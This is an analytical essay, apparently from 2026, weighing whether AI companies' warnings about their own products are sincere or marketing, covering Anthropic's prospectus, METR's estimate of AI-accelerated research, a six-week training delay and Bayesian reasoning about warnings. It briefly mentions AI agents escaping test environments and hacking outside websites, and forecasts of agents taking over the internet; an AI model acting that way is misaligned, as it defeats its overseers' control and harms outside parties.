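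In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the post drew more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

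The chief executives followed, with Dario Amodei publishing an essay that called for a slowdown. He also warned, Ortutay reports, that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the whole internet within a year, and perhaps within six months. Unlike the extinction statement of 2023, this forecast can be checked by September 2027. Amodei and Sam Altman said that governments should regulate the most powerful models and that independent experts should test them before release. President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

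Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had delayed training its next model. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes the essay as a sequel to the one from September.

### Alarm as advertising

Critics had already explained the September warnings as part of the preparations for selling shares. Responding to Coxon's assurance that this was no marketing stunt, Serazio wrote that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising, "intentional or not". Serazio argued that investors who pay a trillion dollars for a company want to believe it owns the most powerful technology in history, and that a technology capable of wiping out civilisation must also be able to handle routine office tasks such as email. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could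 Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI attract press coverage and impress potential investors, while the companies do more harm to the environment.

The Associated Press came to a similar view after talking to analysts and former government evaluators. Its report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), said the companies had used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital, and that they also appeared to want to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

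Serazio's own research complicates his argument. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for people starting businesses. AI companies apparently do not use danger to sell their products when they advertise to ordinary customers. The warnings might still be aimed at investors, but investors can learn how well the products sell from the accounts in the prospectus and do not have to guess from warnings of catastrophe.

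The advertising theory also explains some warnings better than others. A warning that a company's technology may soon be able to do anything flatters the company, but an investor might reasonably decide not to invest because of Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling such a technology.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers, such as the military's use of AI to kill people. This is a fair complaint about warfare and surveillance. It applies less well to another subject the article says the companies would rather avoid, the recent incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside websites. Those incidents are small examples of the loss of control the companies warn about, so a public worried about rogue AI would be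 more likely to ask about them.

### "If they truly believed it, they would stop"

Newport had lost patience in June, after Anthropic's report on self-improvement. His *Dear AI Companies* asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. He calls such announcements "doom trolling". If the companies believe their products might cause widespread harm, he argues, the only moral course is to stop and to spend everything they have on stopping the other developers. If they do not believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

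The dilemma is a serious charge against the companies, but it is little help in judging the danger. People often keep selling things they believe to be harmful. A reader commented on Newport's post that oil companies knew their business posed grave risks and carried on, though they hid the risks instead of advertising them. Anthropic's decision to keep building AI is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't believe its own warnings.

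Newport's underlying disagreement with Anthropic is about the technology. He thinks developers can build very useful AI products without moving towards disaster, and he wants them to promote those products as an ordinary company would. The warnings are inflated if he is right, but if he is wrong, companies that followed his advice would stop mentioning the danger of a dangerous product.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing it if the company no longer believed this last point. He also argues that Anthropic makes its rivals more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's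 safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing about it a few times.

Some of this reply is convincing. Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, others would soon pass the point at which Anthropic stopped. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic's presence makes the industry safer. Amodei's evidence is his own account of recruiting, and he admits that a safety-minded company at the front also speeds up the race. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei barely argues for his assertion that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

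Any developer can also give this reply. OpenAI can say it must not leave the field to Anthropic, and a Chinese developer can say the same about both. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the situation structurally tragic, because a company that stopped would lose its employees to competitors, its valuation would collapse and its investors would sue. Under those pressures, a sincere company and a cynical one would both keep going. Telling them apart requires checking whether a company makes sacrifices it could have avoided and whether it supports limits that would bind it as well as its rivals.

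Amodei proposes several such limits. His essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments and audits, place outside evaluators in AI companies with employee-level access, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. The speed limit would restrict Anthropic more, since its models already help build their successors.

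### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice has been to delay its next model. In an announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and its security against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

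One company's delay probably does little to protect the public while its rivals keep training. But how much the delay reveals about Anthropic's beliefs depends on what the company gave up, not on how much the public benefits. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. If Anthropic's lead over the next developer is three months, six weeks is half of it.

Anthropic had business reasons for some of that sacrifice. Better security, for example, protects its trained models, which are its most valuable property, from theft. Anthropic also kept its existing models on sale throughout, and outsiders can't know what the schedule would have been without the safety concerns. Still, the company gave up more than it would have needed to for publicity alone. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that the delay was only one of several sacrifices, and that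 Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

Amodei announced two other restrictions at the same time. Anthropic will not release new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The pause on releases could lose Anthropic sales if a competitor offers something better in the meantime, but it began only weeks after Anthropic had launched new versions of Claude. Anthropic can still use unreleased models internally during the pause. The 14-day rule delays their use in capability research, but two weeks is short compared with the months between generations of models.

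### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown would delay dangerous AI longer than any company could alone, but companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. By late September, OpenAI's representatives had told reporters that they had discussed a pause with Anthropic, Google and others, according to ABC News.

Such talks expose a weakness in the argument that AI companies lose by warning about their own products. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. If all the leading companies slow down together, each can spend less on racing the others and sell its existing models for longer. A call for everyone to slow down may therefore benefit the industry financially. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of concern than its support for a general slowdown, because its rivals did not have to delay too.

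### What a prospectus has to say

A company selling shares in the United States has less freedom to choose what to warn about than a chief executive giving a speech. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the company's registration document misstated an important fact or left out one it should have included. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

These rules punish omissions as well as lies, but lawyers can guard against an omission by adding a paragraph to the company's list of risks. If AI injures people and the share price collapses, investors will look for a risk the company failed to mention, whereas nobody is likely to sue because a listed disaster never happened. A careful lawyer would therefore mention human extinction whether the company thought its probability was 0.1% or 20%. The list may also help in court, as warning labels helped cigarette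 makers, because the company can argue that it told investors about the danger before they bought shares.

Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page document, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But the second-longest section in that comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, so length is a poor measure of how dangerous a company thinks its product is.

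The wording of Anthropic's filing is more unusual. Besides the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that made headlines, it warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It adds that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt Anthropic, "even if our own models do not cause such harm". In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, an expert said this was "not an ordinary technology risk". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that investors would struggle to weigh such a danger against the technology's promise.

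Almost all of these sentences describe what "could" happen, so they are very hard to prove false. A statement of fact is more informative because it exposes the company to more legal risk. Anthropic made one about the speed of its research. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version of 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed.

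American courts have let investors sue companies for describing a problem as a mere possibility after it had already occurred. That may have given Anthropic's lawyers a reason to change the wording, because an outside evaluator had published its own estimate five days earlier.

### A company that said too little

The evaluator was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Brinsa's more detailed *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) report that most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Those members judged that AI accounted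 for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August, and thought the report understated the acceleration. The report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had seen a private version in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's statements became more alarming between June and November, though not every statement was more alarming than the one before.

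| Date (2026) | Document | What Anthropic said about its pace |
|---|---|---|
| June | *When AI builds itself* | AI is speeding up its work |
| August | Risk report, public version | Significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | Risk report, private version | Best estimate just below twice as fast, but more than twice is plausible |
| Late September | Technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
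| Early November | Prospectus | May imminently reach the threshold of twice as fast |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Has reached the threshold, judging by expected progress |

Anthropic's public statement in August that the acceleration was less than two was true. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An official in the Iraq debate excused exaggeration as a matter of emphasis, whereas Anthropic used emphasis to play down the acceleration, choosing the true statement that sounded calmer.

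METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) differed only modestly from Anthropic's position in practical terms. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

Two months before it offered its shares, Anthropic chose not to claim that AI was doubling the speed of research, although that claim would have made its technology look impressive. This choice still fits poorly with the view that Anthropic exaggerates whatever makes its technology look powerful.

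The choice of document may explain why. Anthropic writes its essays to warn about where AI is heading, but it writes its risk reports to argue that its current models are safe enough to use. The contents pages of its *Risk Report* (2026) include the claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A purely self-interested company would also sound alarmed about the industry's future and calm about the product it sells today. METR's finding is evidence against a general habit of exaggeration, but not against this pattern.

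METR's estimate is uncertain. Its team would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its main analysis of test scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out that condition when it reported in its opening sentence that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

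Outsiders can do little to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster, which is a plausible reason but also a convenient one for a business with trade secrets. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Those readers were still better off than members of Parliament in 1909, because METR was not selling the product, had seen the evidence, and could say where the gaps were.

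The result also showed more acceleration than some disinterested forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the independent researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Company insiders had been saying publicly that things were moving much faster. Anyone who discounted their statements because they held shares would have been further from METR's answer on this question.

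Some outsiders then drew more frightening conclusions than Anthropic had. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, reasoned that because computing power also contributes to progress, software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to achieve that. She raised this to about ten because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff had said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, slightly above her estimate.

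Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and METR treated the polls, which staff answered with emoji, as very loose evidence. Her subtitle says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That claim is about as dramatic as any an AI seller might make, but Cotra works for a nonprofit.

### Sales, valuation and public trust

If alarm is good for business, the effect should be visible in the companies' results. The most striking coincidence began in January, when Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on five kinds of catastrophic risk from AI. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and by spring it was reportedly aiming for $1 trillion. The New Republic says this was no coincidence and calls the essay a pitch deck.

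Yet investors rarely arrange $30 billion in 17 days, so most of them had probably decided to invest before the essay appeared. The essay may have helped a little, but nobody has shown that it did.

Warnings may also have made governments more willing to restrict the companies' products. The American export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came in the same month as Anthropic's report on self-improvement. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, described the stated reason for the order as undefined national security concerns, so it is unclear whether the warnings contributed.

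Public opinion of AI has worsened. A Quinnipiac poll in March found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) blames the industry's own warnings for the change. But answers to a question about daily life may reflect worries about jobs, schools and false information more than fear of extinction.

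Lichtenberg thinks public hostility to data centres also helped the post spread so widely. By September, 64% of Americans thought that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter alone, months before Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg also describes research on how repetition can make a claim seem plausible, whether or not it is true. The post's 100 million views are therefore not evidence that Coxon was right or that the public believed the post.

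The people selling the shares may have been best placed to judge whether the warnings were profitable. The State of AI, published by a marketing company, cites Newport as reporting that some investors had privately asked founders to stop frightening customers. The report is second-hand and names nobody. If it is accurate, some investors had concluded by June that the warnings hurt sales. Amodei issued his most alarming warning three months later.

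## How the cases compare and what a seller's warning is worth as evidence

Nobody has settled whether alarm helps or hurts an AI company's business, but comparing all seven cases shows how much sellers differ.

| Case | Who made the danger | Who sold the remedy | What the seller gained by being believed | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval scare, 1909 | The German navy and its shipyards | British arms firms, including Coventry and Vickers | Orders for guns and mountings | The Admiralty, through its attachés, but not Parliament |
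| Year 2000 bug | The computer industry | Consultants and software firms, some of which had made the faulty programs | Fees and sales of new systems | Organisations that tested their own machines, though many kept the results secret |
| Michelangelo virus, 1992 | An anonymous programmer | Antivirus companies | Sales and publicity | Researchers who recorded infections, as IBM's did |
| Philip Morris | Cigarette makers, including Philip Morris | Philip Morris International | Sales of substitutes and, for Philip Morris USA, rules that protected its market share | Doctors and governments, who had already established the danger |
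| Extinction statement and call for licences, 2023 | AI developers, mainly through models they had yet to build | Nobody yet | Possibly rules that would hold back rivals | Nobody |
| GPT-2 and Claude Mythos | OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the programmers whose flaws Mythos found | Nobody for GPT-2, Anthropic for Mythos | Attention from investors and, for Anthropic, customers for its security products | Rival researchers, software makers and the AI Security Institute |
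| Warnings before the share sales, 2026 | AI developers, including the speakers and their rivals | In part the same companies | Possibly a higher share price and influence over new rules | METR for the speed of research, nobody for extinction |

Mulliner and McAfee came closest to being pure protection sellers, since neither helped create the danger. OpenAI's GPT-2 warning came closest to being a pure maker's warning, because the company feared its own model and had no remedy to sell. Most of the other sellers were mixed. In the cases of the year 2000 bug, Philip Morris, Mythos and the 2026 warnings, a firm that had helped create the danger also sold some protection from it.

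Companies that sell protection from others' threats and companies that warn about their own products differ only in degree. They vary in how much of the danger they cause and, separately, in how much of their income comes from selling the remedy. Philip Morris International makes hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year and gets about two-fifths of its revenue from substitutes. Anthropic's models add to the danger of hacking, but most of its customers buy them for purposes other than defending against it.

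A listener cannot tell whether a warning is accurate from the seller's type alone. McAfee's forecast was far too high, while Medical Manager correctly described the fault in its own software and then charged for the repair. To judge a warning, a listener has to estimate whether the seller would have given it even if there were no danger.

### How far a warning should move a listener

The likelihood ratio makes that estimate exact. It is the probability that the speaker warns if the danger is real, divided by the probability that the speaker warns if it is not.

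Suppose that 100 of 1,000 products are dangerous. Before any warning, a given product has a 10% chance of being dangerous (the prior). A protection seller who profits from alarm issues warnings for 90 of the 100 dangerous products, but also for 720 of the 900 safe ones. Only 90 of those 810 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 11%.

A maker who loses by warning does so much less often. It warns about 30 of the dangerous products and 27 of the safe ones. Of these 57 warnings, 30 are correct, so a warning raises the chance of danger to about 53%. If the warning also advertises the product's power, the maker has more reason to give it. Suppose it warns about 60 of the dangerous products and 360 of the safe ones. A warning then raises the chance of danger to only about 14%.

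| Speaker | Probability of warning if the danger is real | Probability of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection seller | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% | 5% |
| Maker who loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% | 7% |
| Maker who gains a capability signal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% | 7% |

All these numbers are invented, and the result for the maker who loses by warning depends heavily on how often it gives false alarms. If it warned about 90 of the safe products instead of 27, its warnings would raise the chance of danger to 25%, not 53%. The dispute over AI companies' motives is largely about how often they would give false alarms.

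An uninformative warning doesn't change the probability that a product is dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products are dangerous, and a seller warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the safe ones. Then 80 of its 800 warnings are correct, which is the same 10% as before. So if a critic shows that a company would have warned whether or not its product was dangerous, listeners should ignore the warning, but they have no new reason to think the product is safe. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were less likely to warn when the danger was real, for example because it boasted about imaginary dangers while its lawyers kept it quiet about real ones.

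The last column of the table follows from a rule that the blog post *Calibrate Your Ad Response* explains with car advertisements. Viewers who expect an advertisement to improve their opinion of a car are biased, because they could have raised that opinion in advance. Seeing the advertisement can reasonably improve their opinion only if not seeing it would have lowered it. The same rule applies to warnings. The protection seller nearly always raises the alarm, so its silence is more informative than its warning and cuts the estimated chance of danger roughly in half.

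Repeated warnings add less evidence than they seem to. Twenty independent warnings from protection sellers would raise the probability that a threat is real from 10% to about 54%, roughly as much as one warning from a maker who loses by giving it. But sellers in the same industry have similar motives and often repeat the same figures, as when the antivirus firms' trade association repeated McAfee's, so twenty of their warnings may be little better evidence than one.

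How worried a person should be after hearing a warning depends as much on their prior estimate of the risk as on who gives the warning. Andrew Ng roughly calculated the risk of extinction at one in ten million. If he accepted that warnings hurt the AI companies that give them, and multiplied the odds by ten, the risk would still be only one in a million. Much of the disagreement about AI would therefore remain even if everyone agreed about the companies' motives.

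### Why people trust a warning against interest

In 1966, the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested how listeners respond to speakers who argue against their own interests. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* gives the example of a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement and was very persuasive. Later experiments repeatedly found the same effect. Listeners seem to reason that the truth must have outweighed the speaker's interest.

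Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, found a limit to this. They asked 66 students to read the opening of an essay by Bill Johnston, a student applying for a scholarship. Some read a version in which he argued that he should get it, and others read one in which he argued for another finalist. In two further versions, Johnston, who was Black, argued about which group should get scholarships. He favored minority students in one and children of alumni, a group he did not belong to, in the other.

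The readers trusted Johnston more when he gave up his own chance, but not when he argued against his group, possibly because that also looked disloyal. Arguing against his group did surprise them, and in a further experiment this kind of surprise made people examine the arguments more closely.

AI executives who warn about the whole industry argue against their group, while their own company may gain or lose. If the result carries over to them, such a warning should attract attention and scrutiny but not automatic trust. A warning that plainly harms the speaker risks getting too little scrutiny. Petty and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who did not especially enjoy thinking hard checked a message less carefully when the speaker seemed to be arguing against self-interest. Listeners who wrongly believe that AI companies lose by warning may therefore not check the warnings carefully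 enough.

These experiments measured whom people trust, not whom they should trust. Calvert addressed the second question in the Journal of Politics in 1985, using a mathematical model of how a rational decision maker would use imperfect advice. He showed that such a person may have good reason to consult a biased source. Marissa Myers applied his model to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998). She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a bad policy in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

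For example, when a general who favours almost every war recommends another one, the president learns little. If the same general advises against an attack, the president learns that even someone eager to fight thinks it will go badly. Similarly, a cigarette company's denial that smoking was dangerous was almost no evidence that it was safe, but an admission in 1955 would have been strong evidence of the danger.

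The president has to know which way the general leans. If he mistakes an eager general for a reluctant one, he will treat the general's usual recommendation as surprising new evidence. Anyone who applies Calvert's reasoning to AI companies first has to show that the companies would normally prefer to reassure people.

A biased source can still be well informed. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) give the example of a used-car salesman who may know exactly what his cars are worth but overstates it because he profits from the sale. If he always adds $1,000, a buyer who knows this can subtract it and get a better estimate than an honest amateur could provide. If he praises every car equally, his expertise doesn't help the buyer. AI companies, like the salesman, know more than outsiders do. A listener could correct for a steady tendency to exaggerate, but only after comparing many of the companies'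 past statements with what turned out to be true.

### What AI companies gain and lose by warning

Most large companies say little about the gravest dangers of AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 kinds of risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment. Almost none of the 200 companies acknowledged that AI might acquire dangerous abilities or that competition might lead developers to neglect safety.

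The share of American listed companies naming AI in their legally required risk disclosures rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), which examined more than 30,000 annual filings. The AI risks they named were most often legal trouble or competition. The paper also cites research showing that companies tended to play down climate and computer security risks until regulators demanded more disclosure. Meanwhile, the American regulator was warning firms against "AI-washing", or exaggerating what their AI can do.

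Ordinary companies therefore behave much like the maker who loses by warning. They readily exaggerate the power of their technology and rarely volunteer that it may be dangerous. But the study of 200 companies could not include OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose warnings are in dispute, because their shares were not listed at the time.

*AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument as Garrison Lovely's survey of technology leaders, but about developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek, which do not warn either. These firms build similar technology, so they cannot be silent because they have less to warn about. But this does not settle why OpenAI and Anthropic warn, since fear may suit a company that sells to cautious businesses better than one that gives its models away.

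A warning that advertises power can attract customers, but competitors hear it too. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) analyses a laboratory that has found proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing would let outsiders protect themselves. But a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, because advanced projects produce more dangerous findings than others.

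A laboratory with a valuable lead loses most when a rival speeds up, so in Ding's model advanced laboratories publish proof of a danger less often. In his numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with such proof are advanced. The advanced laboratories publish it 18% of the time and the others 28%, so only 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. Knowing this, the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If it sped up every time, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up after a warning would no longer be worthwhile.

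Competitors react to signs of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. He also notes that OpenAI expanded access to its security tools soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, but says no one can tell from the public record whether the announcement was the cause.

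The reward for warning also affects whether warnings make people safer. In Ding's model, a laboratory that gets no outside reward publishes only if it values the added protection more than the harm from a faster race, so its warnings reduce the risk of an accident. With publicity or a subsidy, it may publish even when doing so raises that risk. In the example, warnings lower the risk by 0.024 percentage points when the reward is 3.25 units, but raise it by 0.077 points when the reward is 6.25 units.

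Ding suggests also letting laboratories report to defenders confidentially. In the example, this cuts the share of public warnings that provoke the rival from 61% to 8%. A critic might ask why Anthropic announced Mythos publicly instead of quietly telling the firms whose software it could break into. One answer is that a public warning reaches more defenders, which is also why some laboratories in the model still choose to warn publicly.

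Ding assumes that every warning comes with proof, so a laboratory can hide a danger but cannot exaggerate one. This assumption fits a list of software flaws much better than a forecast of extinction. For AI companies' broader warnings, his analysis mainly shows that critics who say a warning helps a company by attracting customers should also consider the harm to the company from alerting rivals, though nobody has measured which effect is larger.

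### Warnings about future models and rivals' models

The gravest AI warnings concern models that nobody has built yet. A carmaker that said its cars might be dangerously fast in ten years would lose few sales this year, and some buyers would take the statement as a boast. Nobody could test the claim until then. A company therefore risks little by giving a false warning about the distant future, so such a warning is weaker evidence than one about a product already on sale.

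This objection is stronger for customers than for investors. Investors pay for future profits, so a credible warning that future models may be uncontrollable, or that governments may ban them, should lower the price they will pay for shares. The objection also weakens as the predicted date approaches. When Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, he was talking about models that Anthropic might soon be selling.

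A company may also warn that a competitor or a foreign government will build the dangerous system. It is then selling protection again, and the protection it offers is its own success as the careful developer that ought to stay ahead. Anthropic made a similar argument when it said that others would soon have models like Mythos, as did Amodei when he explained why the company should not stop. A firm that wanted government contracts and cautious customers would say this whether or not its rivals were dangerous, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Outsiders can sometimes check it, as when the British government's tests showed that OpenAI was close behind with its own model.

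Since an AI company can have several motives at once, it helps to ask what each of them would lead it to say.

| What the company wants | What it would exaggerate | What it would play down |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | What its models can do | Errors and harm to the people who use them |
| Investors | How fast its models will improve | The chance that it loses control of them or that governments stop their sale |
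| Rules that hold back rivals | The danger from rivals' models and from models anyone can download | The danger from its own |
| Freedom from regulation | Distant dangers, if it mentions any | Harms that its products already cause |
| A reputation for candour | Dangers that all developers share | Its own accidents and mistakes |

A warning deserves the most weight when none of these motives would produce it. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems is a good example, since it gives regulators as much reason to regulate Anthropic as anyone else.

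Most of the talk about how capable the models are fits the table closely. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who calls it part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". A listener who agrees with Bender can still accept such a claim once independent testers have confirmed it, as they did with some of the claims about Mythos.

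### Alarm in place of denial

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, thinks that AI companies have found a new way to avoid regulation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the tobacco industry's response to findings about smoking. In December 1953 the heads of several American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings directly. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube were still using this defence in March 2026, when they argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame those products for addiction.

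Kayser-Bril writes that AI executives direct attention to enormous future harms instead of asking for more evidence of present harm. Even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk from its reactors. He thinks the AI companies' strategy made present dangers such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and let the companies claim that only they could control what they had made.

His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a pause in building new language models, but none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement on extinction in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. According to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act a few months later. He doubts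 that the executives planned this at a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked.

The comparison with tobacco and nuclear power complicates this argument. Those industries denied the danger because admitting it would have hurt their business. If the same is true of AI companies, their warnings go against their own interests. Kayser-Bril therefore has to show that the warnings prevent more regulation of AI companies than they cause. The timing he describes is consistent with that, but the European Union still adopted the AI Act in 2024, which includes duties to assess and disclose risks.

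If the strategy works by distraction, people who hear about extinction should become less worried about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

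Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about discrimination, false information or lost jobs, which remained higher than concern about extinction. In one experiment with 3,000 people, those who read the alarming headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in a later experiment with 4,800 people.

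This is good evidence about ordinary readers, who can worry about two things at once, but Kayser-Bril is mainly concerned with politicians, who have limited time for legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction, counting the experiments against the idea that individuals become distracted but leaving open whether research funding and regulators' agendas are affected.

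The record of legislation does little to support Kayser-Bril's argument either. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the bill about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the surge of investment in AI. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the pause in 2023, so they too have a position to defend. However, anyone can check their examples.

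### What motives cannot show

SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) reports on a briefing with three Spanish specialists and asks how much of the story is science and how much is marketing, but the same statement can be both.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, press this point hardest in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that executives may exploit talk of danger. They say we can learn a little about how far to trust those executives by asking whether such talk is profitable, but almost nothing about how a very intelligent machine would behave, because the danger could be real or imaginary either way. They ask readers to examine the technology and the arguments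 about it instead.

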